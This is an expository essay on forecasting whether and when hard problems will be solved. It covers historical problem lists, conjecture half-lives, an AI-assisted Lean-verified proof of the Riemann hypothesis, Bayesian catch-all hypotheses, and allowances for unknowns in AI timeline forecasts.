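The best way to correct for survivorship bias is to use lists of problems written before anyone knew which would be solved. In 1872 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told an audience in Leipzig that there are things about nature we do not know and never will ("ignoramus et ignorabimus"). In 1880 he listed seven "world riddles". He thought three could never be solved: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He thought another three were hard but solvable: the origin of life, the apparent design in nature, and the origin of thought and language. He was unsure about the seventh, free will.

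In *The Riddle of the Universe* (1899), the zoologist Ernst Haeckel argued that all seven riddles were settled. He thought that evolution explained the ones du Bois-Reymond considered solvable, that his own doctrine of a universal substance explained three others, and that free will was an illusion that needed no explanation.

A stricter count gives one solved riddle, apparent design in nature, which natural selection explains. Even that is a doubtful success for the list, because Darwin had published his theory two decades before du Bois-Reymond drew it up. Two more are matters of judgement. Many philosophers think the problem of free will disappears once we define free will properly, and a physicist may say that motion never needed a cause, or that the question is now about the start of the universe. The other four are open. None of the three riddles du Bois-Reymond called impossible has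 clearly been solved, as he predicted, but two of the three he called solvable are also still open, so his sorting has not yet been tested much.

In Paris in 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert said that the ignorabimus, the claim that some things can never be known, had no place in mathematics. He published 23 problems for the new century, and he was willing to count a problem as solved if someone proved that what it asked for was impossible. His tenth problem asked for a method that decides whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, so mathematicians consider the problem solved.

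By a common tally from before 2026, mathematicians agree that nine of Hilbert's 23 problems are solved. Nine more have partial answers, or answers that some experts don't accept as answers to what Hilbert asked. Three were open, and two are too vague to solve. The first problem, the continuum hypothesis, illustrates why the second group is so large. It is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics. Some mathematicians accept that result as the answer, while others think it means we need better axioms.

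A century later the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Grigori Perelman had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003. As Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) recounts, the institute took until 2010 to award him the prize, and he turned it down. At the end of 2025 the three lists stood as follows:

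| List | Problems | Solved | Partial, disputed or too vague | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World riddles, 1880 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hilbert's problems, 1900 | 23 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Millennium problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The editors of the journal *Science* drew up a longer list in July 2005, with 125 questions for the journal's 125th anniversary. They wanted questions that scientists had a good chance of answering within 25 years, or at least knew how to approach, so the list is biased towards solvable ones. There is no agreed count of how many have been answered, because some could be judged either answered or half answered. One such question was how a skin cell can become a nerve cell. In 2010 researchers at Stanford turned mouse skin cells directly into working nerve cells, but biologists are still studying how the change happens. Another was whether we can predict how proteins will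 fold. The program AlphaFold has predicted the final shapes of most proteins well since 2020, but it doesn't describe the path a protein takes to get there. Other questions on the list, such as what the universe is made of and whether we are alone in it, are clearly still unanswered.

These lists have their own selection effects. Hilbert chose problems he thought would be fruitful, and the Clay Institute chose ones that had gone unsolved for years. But neither could use later success as a reason to include a problem. The lists support a modest version of the first premise, since people have solved some hard problems named in advance, but many remain unsolved after more than a century.

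### How long conjectures stay open

A list gives the fraction of problems that were solved, but a forecaster also wants to know how quickly they were solved. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, tried to measure this for mathematics in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. In 2014 its researchers gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. They updated their list in 2020.

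They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Averaging only the solved conjectures would have given too short a time, because it would ignore those that are still open. The estimator calculates the chance that a conjecture stays open through each year of its age. If 50 conjectures in the sample reach the age of 30 and mathematicians resolve 2 of them in the following year, the chance of staying open through that year is 48 ÷ 50 = 96%. Multiplying these yearly chances gives the chance of staying open to any age, and an unsolved conjecture counts for as many years as it has existed.

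The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 117 years. The chance that a conjecture is still open after *t* years is then

2^(−*t*/117).

That comes to about 94% still open after ten years, so roughly 6% of open conjectures are solved in any decade. The curve has a constant hazard rate, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one.

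The estimate covers only conjectures notable enough for Wikipedia and is subject to both biases described above. The formula also assumes that mathematicians will eventually resolve every conjecture, because an exponential curve falls towards zero. The data can't confirm this, since a sample that spans a few centuries could fit such a curve quite well even if a few per cent of the conjectures could never be resolved.

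Still, the curve fits the advance lists reasonably well. It predicts that 52% of Hilbert's problems would be solved after 125 years. The actual figure is 39% on the strict count (9 of 23) and 78% counting partial and disputed answers (18 of 23). For the seven Millennium problems, it predicts 7 × (1 − 2^(−25/117)) ≈ 0.96 solutions by the end of 2025, and one had been solved by then. With so few problems, the close match is partly luck, but there was no evidence from that list up to 2025 that the old rate had changed.

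### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous item on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to complex numbers *s*, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a smooth formula that estimates it. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

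For a century, people have made poor forecasts about when unsolved problems will be solved. The mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel liked to recall that around 1920 Hilbert told an audience he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved. Hilbert said the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody there would see a proof that the number 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The order has been the reverse of the one he predicted, since Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* gave a more cautious forecast in 2018, saying that a proof might come tomorrow or take a century or more. The article was prompted by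 a claimed proof from Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, which was found almost at once not to work.

Expectations in 2026 were mostly low. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In August researchers at Anthropic reported that their language model Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a related result in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

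In October Tao named 2050, but sources differ on what the date was for. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he meant the proof itself, while *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Zador, says he meant only further progress towards it. Understanding AI also reports that prediction markets gave low odds, and that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

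One strong hint came that month. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, namely that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they could lie. Human experts had already worked through the proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released it with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the method. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. His proof depends on a technique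 from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

If that outline is correct, the main ingredient had been available for 57 years. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, though he warns that he is not a mathematician. That would make Tao's first option wrong, but Tao's second may still be right. A route from Stepanov's setting to the whole numbers seems like a new connection between familiar things, the kind Sinclair-Desgagné thinks people can search for.

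### What the checkers certified

A day later, volunteers who work on Lean and on Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Some newspapers attributed the statement to the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and to the Mathlib Initiative. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities made the statement and the two organizations endorsed it.

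The volunteers checked four things. The formal statement of the hypothesis was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's release, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled his code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Then several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof.

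The third check matters because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. *Science* included the Riemann hypothesis in its list of 125 questions, but the printed question was whether the interesting zeros all have the form *a* + *bi*. Every complex number has that form, so the answer to the printed question is trivially yes.

Alpöge also claims the generalised hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions, but the communities' statement certifies only the original. Very little doubt remains about the proof of the original, because it could be wrong only if all the checkers shared a flaw, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

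The open questions are mostly about understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, an unnamed expert says of Alpöge's note that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has championed Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics himself.

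Others are shortening the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation for human readers but leaves one of the necessary estimates unproved. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a rival draft of about 900 pages, which mathematicians are still reading.

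The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians (*Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, International Business Times). The institute's officers called the announcement historic in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) and said that the road to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. They added that the principles behind the rules, which concern understanding as well as correctness, still hold.

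This makes the proof an odd case for the induction that mysteries yield to ordinary explanations. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and they now have excellent reason to, but they don't yet know why it is true. A forecaster who asked in 2025 whether anyone would prove it by 2030 should count this as a yes, but the question of whether anyone would understand why it is true is still open.

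### When the tools change

On the AI Impacts curve, 37% of conjectures are still open after 167 years, so the Riemann hypothesis had not lasted unusually long. But the number of Millennium problems that seem to have been resolved in one year is unusual. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled".

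Suppose both results stand. At the historical rate, a given problem has a 1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year. If the six problems are independent, the chance that at least two are solved in the same year is about 1 in 2,000. That figure overstates the surprise, because 2026 was singled out for being remarkable, but the chance of two solutions in at least one year since 2000 is still little more than 1%. A change in the rate is a far better explanation than luck.

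The superforecasters had already allowed for some change. At the old rate, the chance of a solution to one of the six open problems was about 3.5% in a whole year, and the superforecasters gave 10% for a shorter period. The result suggests that someone who relied on the old rate alone would have done worse, but one event that the superforecasters gave a 10% chance doesn't show that they were wrong.

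AI Impacts' curve couldn't have provided much basis for predicting this. The Kaplan–Meier method pools conjectures by age, so one that was 20 years old in 1890 is grouped with one that was 20 years old in 1990. If mathematicians had become twice as fast in between, the curve would blend the two speeds. A half-life estimated from past conjectures also reflects how many people were working then, what tools they had, and which problems they were willing to try. For example, International Business Times notes that many experts spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no clear way to approach it. A laboratory can run a program on a problem even if no mathematician would risk a career on it.

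Separate evidence suggests that the tools have changed. In 2024 Buzzard began a multi-year project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof in eleven days, and that the only mathematics people wrote was the one line stating the theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts the proof at about fourteen million lines. This measures how fast machines can translate a proof that people already had, not how fast they can find one, but checking used to be one of the slow parts of mathematics.

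Replacing the old half-life with one based on 2026 would be a mistake. When a new tool arrives, the problems it suits may be solved quickly, leaving the ones it doesn't suit, so the rate could rise sharply and then drop. One year is too little data to tell whether the four remaining Millennium problems will be solved next or are the ones these methods can't solve.

We also can't assume the new rate applies to the other lists. A computer can check a proof in a day, so researchers can try huge numbers of ideas and discard the failures with little effort. Answers to most of the questions in *Science* can't be checked that quickly. One question is whether an effective HIV vaccine is feasible, and however quickly someone designs a candidate, researchers still have to run a trial and wait to see who gets infected.

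## How can a forecast allow for something nobody has thought of?

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses without considering any others, but needs a complete list of hypotheses to calculate the probability of either one. The forecaster multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by its *likelihood*, which is how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. The result is then divided by the sum of the same products for every hypothesis on the list. If the true hypothesis is missing, that sum is too small, and the calculated probabilities of the listed hypotheses are too high.

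Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, gives an example from astronomy. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, like the Moon's. The Copernican system predicted this and the Ptolemaic system ruled it out, so anyone who considered only those two would have become sure that Copernicus was right. But Tycho Brahe had proposed a third system, in which the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. It predicted the phases equally well and also explained why astronomers saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars. Copernicans could explain that only by supposing the stars were extremely far away.

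Tycho's system was already in print, so a careful astronomer could have added it to the list of theories. To cover theories that nobody has proposed yet, the philosopher Abner Shimony completed the list with a catch-all hypothesis. A forecaster can give the catch-all a prior, but will have trouble updating it when evidence comes in.

### The likelihood of "something else"

Suppose a new kind of battery keeps failing after 200 charges. The engineers think the cause is an impurity in the electrolyte (60%) or cracks in an electrode (30%), and they keep 10% for a cause they haven't thought of. They purify the electrolyte, and the next battery fails too. If an impurity were to blame, the chance of another failure would be 10%, since purifying sometimes misses things. If cracks were to blame, it would be 90%. Call the chance of another failure from an unlisted cause *q*. The three products are

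0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and 0.1 × *q*.

If *q* is 90%, the catch-all rises from 10% to about 21%. If *q* is 10%, it falls to about 3%. To choose between these values, the engineers would have to know whether purifying the electrolyte removes the unknown cause, which they can't know without knowing what the cause is.

Salmon calls the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future history of science. He proposes comparing only the theories people have stated. In the battery example, cracks are now 0.27 ÷ 0.06 = 4.5 times as probable as an impurity whatever *q* is, because the catch-all appears in both probabilities and cancels. This ratio is enough for engineers deciding what to test next, but it doesn't tell them how likely cracks are to be the cause. Someone asking whether an approach will ever reach its goal wants a probability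 of that kind, which the comparison can't provide.

Statisticians had argued about this well before Shimony, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Leonard Savage said that a list "can always be completed" by adding "something else". He admitted that the likelihoods would be vague, but thought the probability of "something else" was usually very small. George Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley then offered to give all unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε and to treat his other probabilities as conditional on none of them being true. Barnard answered that the choice of ε, which mathematicians use for tiny quantities, had "an emotional significance", and that its value could be anything up to 1.

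Conditional answers can still be useful. Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal that might, for all he knew, turn into gas without melting. If we assume that it has a melting point, we can use a thermometer reading to work out which values are probable, without having to say how probable the reading would be if it had none. Barnard worried about what people do with such answers. If one forecaster gives a technology a 30% chance after considering three obstacles, and another gives a different technology 30% after considering ten, the two figures depend on different assumptions and may not justify the same bet. Egon Pearson, another statistician in the discussion, suggested drily that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer.

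Savage's assurance that the catch-all is small is also open to challenge. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the day supported those theories about as well as the ones they held. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*, and his main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that the problem undermines arguments by elimination, the kind that Comte and Newcomb relied on. But Stanford's evidence comes from fundamental theories, and applying it to the battery would be a stretch, because engineers who have repaired a thousand similar batteries have probably seen most of the ways they fail.

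People may also be unable to hold beliefs about a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that "none of the above" makes sense only against some total set of possibilities, and that a person who cannot describe part of that set seems to have no grasp of the whole. They concede that this argument may rule out too much, since people hold beliefs about plenty of things they can't describe precisely, but they still deny that a rational person must always keep a catch-all.

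### When a new possibility turns up

Suppose a forecaster without a catch-all thinks that a technology will come by route A (60%) or route B (40%), and then hears of a third, route C. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not cover this change, which is called awareness growth. Route C was not on the list, so it had no probability to update. Listing it earlier at 0% would not have helped, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero.

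Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. When ordinary evidence rules out a possibility, a Bayesian shares its probability among the survivors in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø run the process backwards, so that a new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion. If the forecaster gives route C 25%, the remaining 75% goes to A and B in the old ratio of 3 to 2:

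A = 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, B = 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%, C = 25%.

A was one and a half times as probable as B before, and it still is.

Karni and Vierø consider several kinds of discovery. Columbus discovered a new outcome, since he could not have included an unknown continent among the possible results of his voyage. The discovery of nuclear fission gave people a new way to produce known outcomes, electricity and explosions. A third kind of discovery connects things people already know about. French doctors in Panama knew about water, mosquitoes and yellow fever, but not the link between them. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried the fever.

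The rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. It fixes the ratio between A and B but not the probability of C, so the forecaster could have given C 5% under the same rule.

A catch-all makes the process more orderly. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes setting aside an event for whatever is "not yet understood" and dividing it with each discovery. Suppose a forecaster starts with 54% for A, 36% for B and 10% for something else. Route C might take 6 of those 10 points and leave 4, with A and B unchanged. But if C should get 25%, the catch-all can't cover it. To keep 5% in reserve as well, the forecaster has to cut A and B to a combined 70%, or 42% and 28% if their ratio stays the same. A discovery that needs more than the whole catch-all is some evidence that the catch-all was too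 small, and a reason to set aside more next time.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can change the ratios too. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests something you had not thought of, that they might be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both of those possibilities.

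The age of the Sun is a scientific example. Someone who read Thomson's paper in 1862 might have thought an age below 100 million years ten times as probable as one above 300 million. Learning that atoms might contain a large store of energy should have lowered that ratio, because it would have removed much of the objection to an older Sun, even though it added no new ages to consider.

One defence of the rule splits such cases into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then changes them through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps for the person to learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks philosophers first need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes, and only then a rule for assigning probabilities to the new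 set. Schipper (2025), in a preliminary note, shows that someone even slightly less than fully confident in their original probabilities may appear to break the rule, because they may switch to a different set of starting probabilities when they learn of a new possibility.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios between probabilities should stay fixed when the discovery has no bearing on the possibilities being compared. For example, a new type of wind turbine might lower the probability of two fusion reactor designs without changing the ratio between them, while a new superconductor could favour the design that needs stronger magnets.

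All these rules apply after somebody has thought of the new possibility, but a forecaster has to give a number before then. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, but the probability in that model describes the expectations revealed by a person's choices, not what the person should expect. To estimate that, forecasters have to look at how often arguments fail, or how often surprises have turned up before.

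### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the event and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a detailed model gives a technology a 1% chance of arriving by 2040. The forecaster thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound, and would give the technology a 30% chance if it isn't. The combined figure is

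0.01 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

That figure is nearly seven times the model's estimate, and almost nine tenths of it comes from the case where the model is wrong. The correction is largest when the model's estimate is closest to 0% or 100%. With the same doubts about the model, an estimate of 50% would become 46%, and one of 99% would fall to about 85%.

Ord and colleagues were concerned with disasters, where allowing for a flawed argument can change the estimate enormously. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the combined probability is just over one in a million. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true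 rate of serious error should be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model built from it, and correct calculations. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about an 80% chance of being sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heat. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 was a failure of modelling. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

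Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error nobody has noticed. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, took about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk being estimated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found and repaired a gap in the argument. It had counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed.

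Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first, since both would have to fail. This is their reply to the objection that no argument can be good enough because some chance of error always remains. A second argument helps a technology forecaster only if it is independent of the first. Two models that extrapolate the same trend in computing power, for example, will tend to fail together.

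The formula's weak point is the chance of X if the argument fails, which is hard to estimate for the same reason as the catch-all. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know much about this chance for the Large Hadron Collider. In the earlier example, lowering it from 30% to 5% reduces the answer to 1.8%, and raising it to 60% increases the answer to 12.8%. A technology forecaster is somewhat better placed, because base rates don't depend on the details of the failed model. Someone who stops trusting an elaborate argument about a mathematical conjecture can still use how often mathematicians have solved such conjectures.

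### Counting the kinds seen only once

Past surprises can supply an estimate of their own. During the Second World War, Alan Turing needed to estimate the probability of things that had not yet turned up in his samples of enemy messages. His assistant I. J. Good, who also took part in the discussion with Savage and Barnard, published the method in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

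number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations.

Suppose a historian records the main cause of delay in 50 large engineering projects and finds 20 different causes, 9 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next project will be delayed mainly by a cause not on the list is 9 ÷ 50 = 18%.

This works because we can treat each of the 50 projects as if it had come last. Its cause would then have been new only if it appeared in none of the other 49. That is true of nine projects, so the last project would have revealed a new cause nine times out of 50. The more causes that appear only once in a record, the further the list of causes probably is from complete.

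There are other rules for the same job. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a family of them in which the chance that the next item is new equals

(α × number of kinds so far + θ) ÷ (number of observations so far + θ).

The number θ reflects how strongly the forecaster expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind raises that expectation. With α = 0 and θ = 1, this is a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. For the historian's 50 projects it gives 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, however many causes have turned up. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the same record gives (0.5 × 20 + 1) ÷ 51, or about 22%. Schipper shows how to work out a person's α and θ from the bets they would accept. Those bets reveal what the person believes but don't settle which values are right. The rules in this family also obey reverse Bayesianism,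 because adding a new kind changes the probability of every known kind by the same factor.

Good–Turing doesn't require choosing α and θ, but someone still has to decide what counts as a kind of cause. If the historian merges "late steel" and "late concrete" into "late materials", two causes that each appeared once become one that appeared twice, and the estimate falls from 18% to 14%. The method also estimates only how often a new cause will turn up, not how serious it will be, and a new cause could delay a project by a week or end it.

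Its central assumption is that the next observation comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Schipper's rules similarly assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter, so a familiar item followed by a new one is as probable as the reverse. He notes that this may be reasonable for a funding agency that picks research projects the same way each year. The assumption fails when the process changes. Someone who has collected butterflies on one island for years and seldom finds a new species should expect to find many new ones on another island, but the old record won't show how many.

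Technology fairly often creates conditions that past records don't cover. A list of what delayed projects run by people may be a poor guide to projects in which machines do much of the work, because machines bring new ways of failing and remove some old ones. The half-life of mathematical conjectures had the same weakness as a guide once machines joined the search for proofs.

### What AI forecasters did

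Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have often included an explicit allowance for what their models leave out. One of the best-known examples is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it.

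She divided 90% of the weight in her forecast among six estimates, or anchors, and kept the other 10% for the possibility that none of them was right. Three of the anchors assumed a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain, trained on tasks of short, medium or long duration, and she gave these 20%, 30% and 15%. She gave 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome, 10% to one based on the computation done by evolution, and 5% to one based on the computation a brain does while a child grows up.

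Because the reserved tenth has no date attached, the probability of transformative AI can never rise above 90% in her forecast. In terms of the flawed-argument formula, she set P(not A) at 10% and the chance of success in that case at zero. If half of the reserved cases would still have produced transformative AI by 2100, her figure for that year should have been 5 percentage points higher. Reserving the tenth delayed her median date, about 2050, only slightly, because the forecast reaches 50% when the six anchors taken together reach 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56% instead of 50%.

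Some critics thought 10% was far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that nobody had good reason to expect advanced AI to use computation the way a brain or evolution does, which in effect put most of the probability in the catch-all. He and Cotra disagreed about the size of Barnard's ε, and neither had a record of similar forecasts from which to estimate it.

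Two years later Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. One reason was that she had come to think training on short tasks was more likely to be enough, so she changed the relative weights of anchors already on her list. She had also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. The report's clearest known error so far is therefore a wrong value for a quantity it already included, and a reserve for unlisted models gave no protection against that.

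*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a forecast that made a different allowance for the unknown. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were forecasting the first "superhuman coder", a system that can do the programming at an AI company much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One of their models first estimated when AI would reach a high score on a set of research engineering tasks. It then added time for six named gaps between doing well on such a test and doing the real job, such as handling large bodies of code and working without constant feedback. It also included a seventh gap for difficulties they hadn't listed. Lifland's central estimate for this last gap was about half a year, with a range from one month to two and a half years.

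The model included an allowance, measured in months, for unknown unknowns. Lifland then made a second allowance for the chance that the model was wrong. The model's median date was December 2028, and his overall median was 2030.

In December 2025, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, released a successor, the AI Futures Model. Its dates for fully automated coding were three to five years later than the old model's. Lifland wrote that he was glad he had moved his earlier forecast later to allow for unknown unknowns, since 2030 now looked closer to the truth than 2028. He adjusted the new model's median in the same way, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for limitations and mistakes he didn't know about and for possible shortages of training data that the model left out. He said he would have adjusted it more if the new model had not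 been better tested than the old one.

It is too early to judge any of these allowances, because none of the median dates has arrived. Lifland's verdict on his 2025 adjustment only compares one forecast with another. Rapid progress in AI during 2026 is a reason not to assume that the later date will prove more accurate.

The forecasters chose all these allowances by judgement. Cotra didn't base her 10% on how often earlier forecasts had left out the right model, and Lifland and Jurkovic didn't base their half-year on a record of gaps that earlier forecasters had missed. Lifland's second adjustment comes closest to a derivation, because he looked at how the previous model had gone wrong and considered how much better the new one was, but one previous model is a sample of one. Good–Turing can't help much either, since a list of six gaps, each thought of once, gives an estimate of 6 ÷ 6 = 100%.

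These allowances can also only move the forecast arrival of AI later. Reserving probability without a date, adding months for unlisted gaps and pushing back a median all assume that surprises slow progress rather than speed it up.

A chosen number can still be useful if the forecaster states it separately, as Cotra and Lifland did, because readers can then replace it with their own. Someone who thinks Cotra should have reserved 20% can scale down her six weights so that they total 80%. The median then falls where the anchors taken together reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 63% instead of 56%. Someone who sides with Yudkowsky and reserves 60% gets a forecast that never reaches 50%, and would need some assumption about when the unlisted methods might arrive to get a median.

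## Do unforeseen developments make a breakthrough come sooner or later?

Forecasters who add months for gaps they haven't listed assume the unknown will cause delay. The pseudonymous American writer Gwern Branwen thinks a more common mistake is to overlook ways for a technology to succeed. In *Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths*, he describes pessimists who picture one way of building something, find a step that looks too hard, and conclude that nobody will build it. But the builders could do that step differently or find a design that doesn't need it.

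A goal is *conjunctive* if every listed step must succeed, and *disjunctive* if any one of several routes is enough. A disjunctive goal is out of reach only if every route fails, including routes nobody has proposed, so refuting one route does little to show that the goal is unattainable.

Gwern thinks most technological goals are disjunctive, meaning they can be reached in more than one way. A critic of the Montgolfier brothers would have been right that hot-air balloons would never lead to flight like a bird's, but wrong that people could not fly. Vacuum tubes could only shrink so far, but computers kept shrinking because transistors replaced the tubes. The Manhattan Project worked on several ways of making uranium and plutonium for a bomb at the same time, and although each faced formidable obstacles, only one had to work.

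Gwern mentions that cost was not a constraint on that project, and this limits his argument more than he admits. Most developers can afford to try only one or two routes, so a forecast for 2040 should count only the routes that somebody is likely to fund by then. Most of his examples are also technologies that were eventually developed, so they have the same survivorship bias as a list of solved problems.

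He accepts conjunctive arguments in two situations. One is when a law of nature blocks every route. His example is cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. It would be a sound objection to cryonics if the information in a brain disappeared within hours of death, because no future technique could recover it. He rejects the more usual argument, which multiplies a 10% chance of dying in a hospital by a 10% chance of prompt preservation, a 10% chance that the cryonics company survives, and so on. People can die elsewhere and still be preserved, and the bodies a company stores don't necessarily thaw if it goes bankrupt.

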